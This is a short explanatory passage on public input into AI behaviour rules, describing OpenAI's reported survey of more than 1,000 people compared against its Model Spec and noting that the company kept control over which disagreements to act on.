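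Developers have also begun to compare public opinion with their existing rules. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that it had asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out the behavior it wants. The company said that people mostly agreed with the document, and it changed some of the wording where they didn't. This gave the participants more influence than a poll would have, since their answers altered a document that affects how ChatGPT treats all its users. But OpenAI chose the questions and decided which disagreements to act on, and the participants had no way to overrule it.
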